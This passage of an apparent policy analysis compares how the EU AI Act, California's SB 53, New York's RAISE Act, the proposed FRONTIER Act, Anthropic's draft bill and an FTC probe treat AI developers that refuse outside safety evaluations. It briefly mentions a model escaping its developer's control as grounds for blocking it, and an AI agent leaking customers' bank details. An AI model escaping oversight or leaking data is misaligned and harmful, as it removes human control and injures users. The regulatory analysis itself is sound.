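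xAI signed the safety and security chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. It can therefore use the code to show that it manages systemic risk, but must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta's refusal had little immediate effect on its existing models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta had released Llama 4 in April 2025. Any newer model that Meta offers in the EU must comply from the start.

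### Inspection and fines

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. The €15 million figure matters more to small companies, and is 30% of a year's sales for a developer with a turnover of €50 million.

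A developer can be fined just for refusing an evaluation. The AI Office can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, and even for source code. It can open an evaluation without first proving that the model is dangerous, either because the provider's documents left unclear whether the provider complies or to investigate a systemic risk. If officials find a serious problem, the Commission can tell the provider to withdraw the model from the European market.

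The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler explained in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code by then or to be complying with the code's three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models, which could help it learn about a developer that discloses little. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have taken public action against Meta or any other non-signatory.

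The office may not have the staff to use its powers often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Limited staff may matter most for non-signatories, because officials can check signatories against a text they know well but have to assess each non-signatory's alternative way of complying separately.

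The EU has already amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. It did not postpone the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The state can seek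 up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state opened a registration portal in November, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally approved. A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027.

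Neither the California law nor the New York one gives officials a general power to test a model or stop its release. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators then weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. A developer can therefore refuse every outside evaluator without breaking SB 53. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, however, so the public can see if it uses none. The state could fine a developer for falsely claiming that outsiders had tested a model for catastrophic risk.

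The fines are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share of Anthropic's. The laws probably influence developers more through publicity and through the arguments a disclosed incident would give injured people in court. They also give a developer a reason to word its framework cautiously, because SB 53 requires it to follow whatever it publishes.

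### Attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a statute that replaces them, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

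In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

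California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If Congress passed strong rules, a developer could often satisfy these states by following the federal rules. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, but that argument is weaker for these laws than for AI laws in general. Pre-emption makes the greatest difference when the federal rules are weaker or when nobody enforces them.

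### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main federal bill on catastrophic risk from AI, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit.

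The highest level of requirements in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. They would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator would report at least every six months on the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. A company that refused to comply would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

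The injunction would matter more than the fine, because a company that disobeys a court order is in contempt, and a judge can raise the fines until it complies. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine would take about eleven minutes of each day's revenue. The EU's maximum fine on the same revenue would be $1.41 billion, equal to nearly four years of daily FRONTIER penalties for a single violation.

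The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one would last 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

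Refusing an evaluation would not by itself justify suspending a model. The Secretary needs a written factual basis for finding an imminent risk, and a developer that kept evaluators out would withhold some of the best evidence. The bill partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to record any limits on their access and by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time. Its sponsors could fix this by letting the Secretary suspend a new release until the developer gives the evaluator access, but that would come close to the licensing system the Trump administration has ruled out.

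The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June export order against Anthropic, or at least forced the Commerce Department to explain it. However, Lutnick's stated reason was use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could avoid the new procedure by giving the same reason.

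In exchange, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. They would keep general laws, protections for children and rules for their own purchasing. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, and could sue developers that break the federal rules unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violations. This would give the public some protection if the federal government lost interest in enforcement. But developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks, so if pre-emption began immediately, there could be a period when neither state nor federal duties applied.

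In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, and a technology industry coalition has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

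### Anthropic's draft and a Senate proposal

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarised it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

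The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards.

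Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Hashim is probably right about speed, since Lutnick took two models off the market with a letter in June, whereas a judge would need evidence and at least a short hearing. Evaluators who only have to register, rather than get a licence, would also have less to lose by approving a bad model.

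Anthropic has a better reason than most companies to want a judge involved. Within four months in 2026, the government excluded it from defence systems and used an export rule to shut down its newest products, both with little or no notice. A court hearing would protect any developer against an official with a grudge. The draft's critics could accept the need for a hearing and still want the Secretary to have the power to impose a short pause while the court decides.

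Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had made openly since June. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite the part overriding state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws, and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. A duty of care could affect a developer that refuses testing, because after an accident a court could treat the refusal as evidence of carelessness.

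| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | What the government can do if a developer refuses evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | Fine it up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 53 in force, RAISE registration due by 1 January | Nothing for the refusal itself, but it can fine false or missing disclosures |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Seek up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order, for the largest developers |
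| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Block the model only if it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC already has power over nearly every company that sells AI to Americans, and in October 2026 it used that power to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar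 demands.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A developer that never signed a testing agreement may therefore have to hand over the test results it declined to share, at least where they bear on possible harm to consumers. The FTC cannot use the demand to make the developer run a new test.

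A settlement could go further. After accusing Facebook of misleading users about privacy, the FTC obtained an order in 2012 that required independent assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly require outside safety testing. The developer would have to agree to it, but if it refused, it would face a lawsuit instead of carrying on as before.

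The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as the deceptive claims that can make a voluntary pledge risky. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI agent that leaks customers' bank details easily meets this test, but the test is a poor fit for a model that might help a terrorist make a weapon, because the likely victims may have no connection with the product and the harm has not happened.

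The investigation could also discourage developers from making promises. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check those commitments against what they tell Congress and regulators. A statute avoids this problem by requiring the disclosure from everyone.

### Law compared with agreement

Legislation can cover a developer that refuses every agreement, but only if the developer meets its definitions. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computing needed to fall under FRONTIER or SB 53. Under FRONTIER, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. An agreement, by contrast, can cover any model that both sides think worth testing. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market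 and mostly leave out models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 and FRONTIER cover some of that internal use.

Agreements are usually faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. More than five years passed between the proposal and the date when regulators could first fine a developer under those rules. Legislation can take less time, though. California's legislature received SB 53 in January 2025, and the law was in force a year later.

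Officials learn a great deal from voluntary testing, partly because developers' own engineers help them. A company that admits evaluators only under court order may answer each question as narrowly as it can. FRONTIER is meant to get expertise from private evaluators instead. Each developer would choose and pay its own, much as companies hire financial auditors, so an evaluator that wants to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. To discourage leniency, the bill provides that an evaluator can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it would also shield evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

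A statute is harder to undo than an agreement. Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order on the day he took office, but repealing FRONTIER would take a vote of Congress. Companies can also read a statute, whereas *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that even the coverage of the White House's unpublished testing framework was unclear. Statutes also have weaknesses. The EU delayed part of the AI Act before it applied, Congress could override SB 53, and a developer can challenge a law in court. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on disclosing training data, arguing that it forced the company to speak and took its trade secrets.

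### Developers that move or withhold products

A developer can avoid a law by not offering its models where the law applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new model that handles images out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but restored the service about four weeks later with more privacy information and controls. Withdrawal gives rivals a chance to win the developer's users there, but if the model has no close substitute, it can hurt the region's businesses and users more than the developer.

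Whether a developer's threat to leave is credible depends largely on the size of the market. Suppose a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue makes a fifth of its sales in Europe at a 20% profit, or $1.88 billion a year. It would still make money there if it paid the maximum fine of $1.41 billion every year, and obeying the law would almost certainly cost less. A developer that earns $20 million a year in Europe would leave if compliance cost $30 million. Strict rules are therefore more likely to drive products out of a small market than a large one.

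A developer can avoid regulation more effectively by refusing to sell in a jurisdiction than by moving its headquarters out of it. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put a model on the European market, and a company that left San Francisco for Texas would still have customers in California. The Act is hardest to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights and has no staff, bank account or paying customers in Europe. The Commission could fine it but might never collect, and Europeans could still obtain the model from copies hosted elsewhere.

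### Britain's preference for international principles

Britain has so far avoided this risk by not passing a general law on advanced AI. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

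This order has practical advantages for a country of Britain's size. A developer could leave the British market more easily than the American or European one, and it would have less reason to leave if the G20 countries all asked for the same checks. Google DeepMind is also based in London, and its voluntary cooperation gives British officials knowledge they might lose in a fight over a new law.

The disadvantage is that countries, like companies, can decline an agreement. The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation, Uuk noted, though the EU and more than 20 countries support a separate proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. G20 principles would ordinarily not be binding, and even a binding treaty would need national laws before a court could fine a company. Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer can legally refuse to let Britain's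 AI Security Institute test its model.
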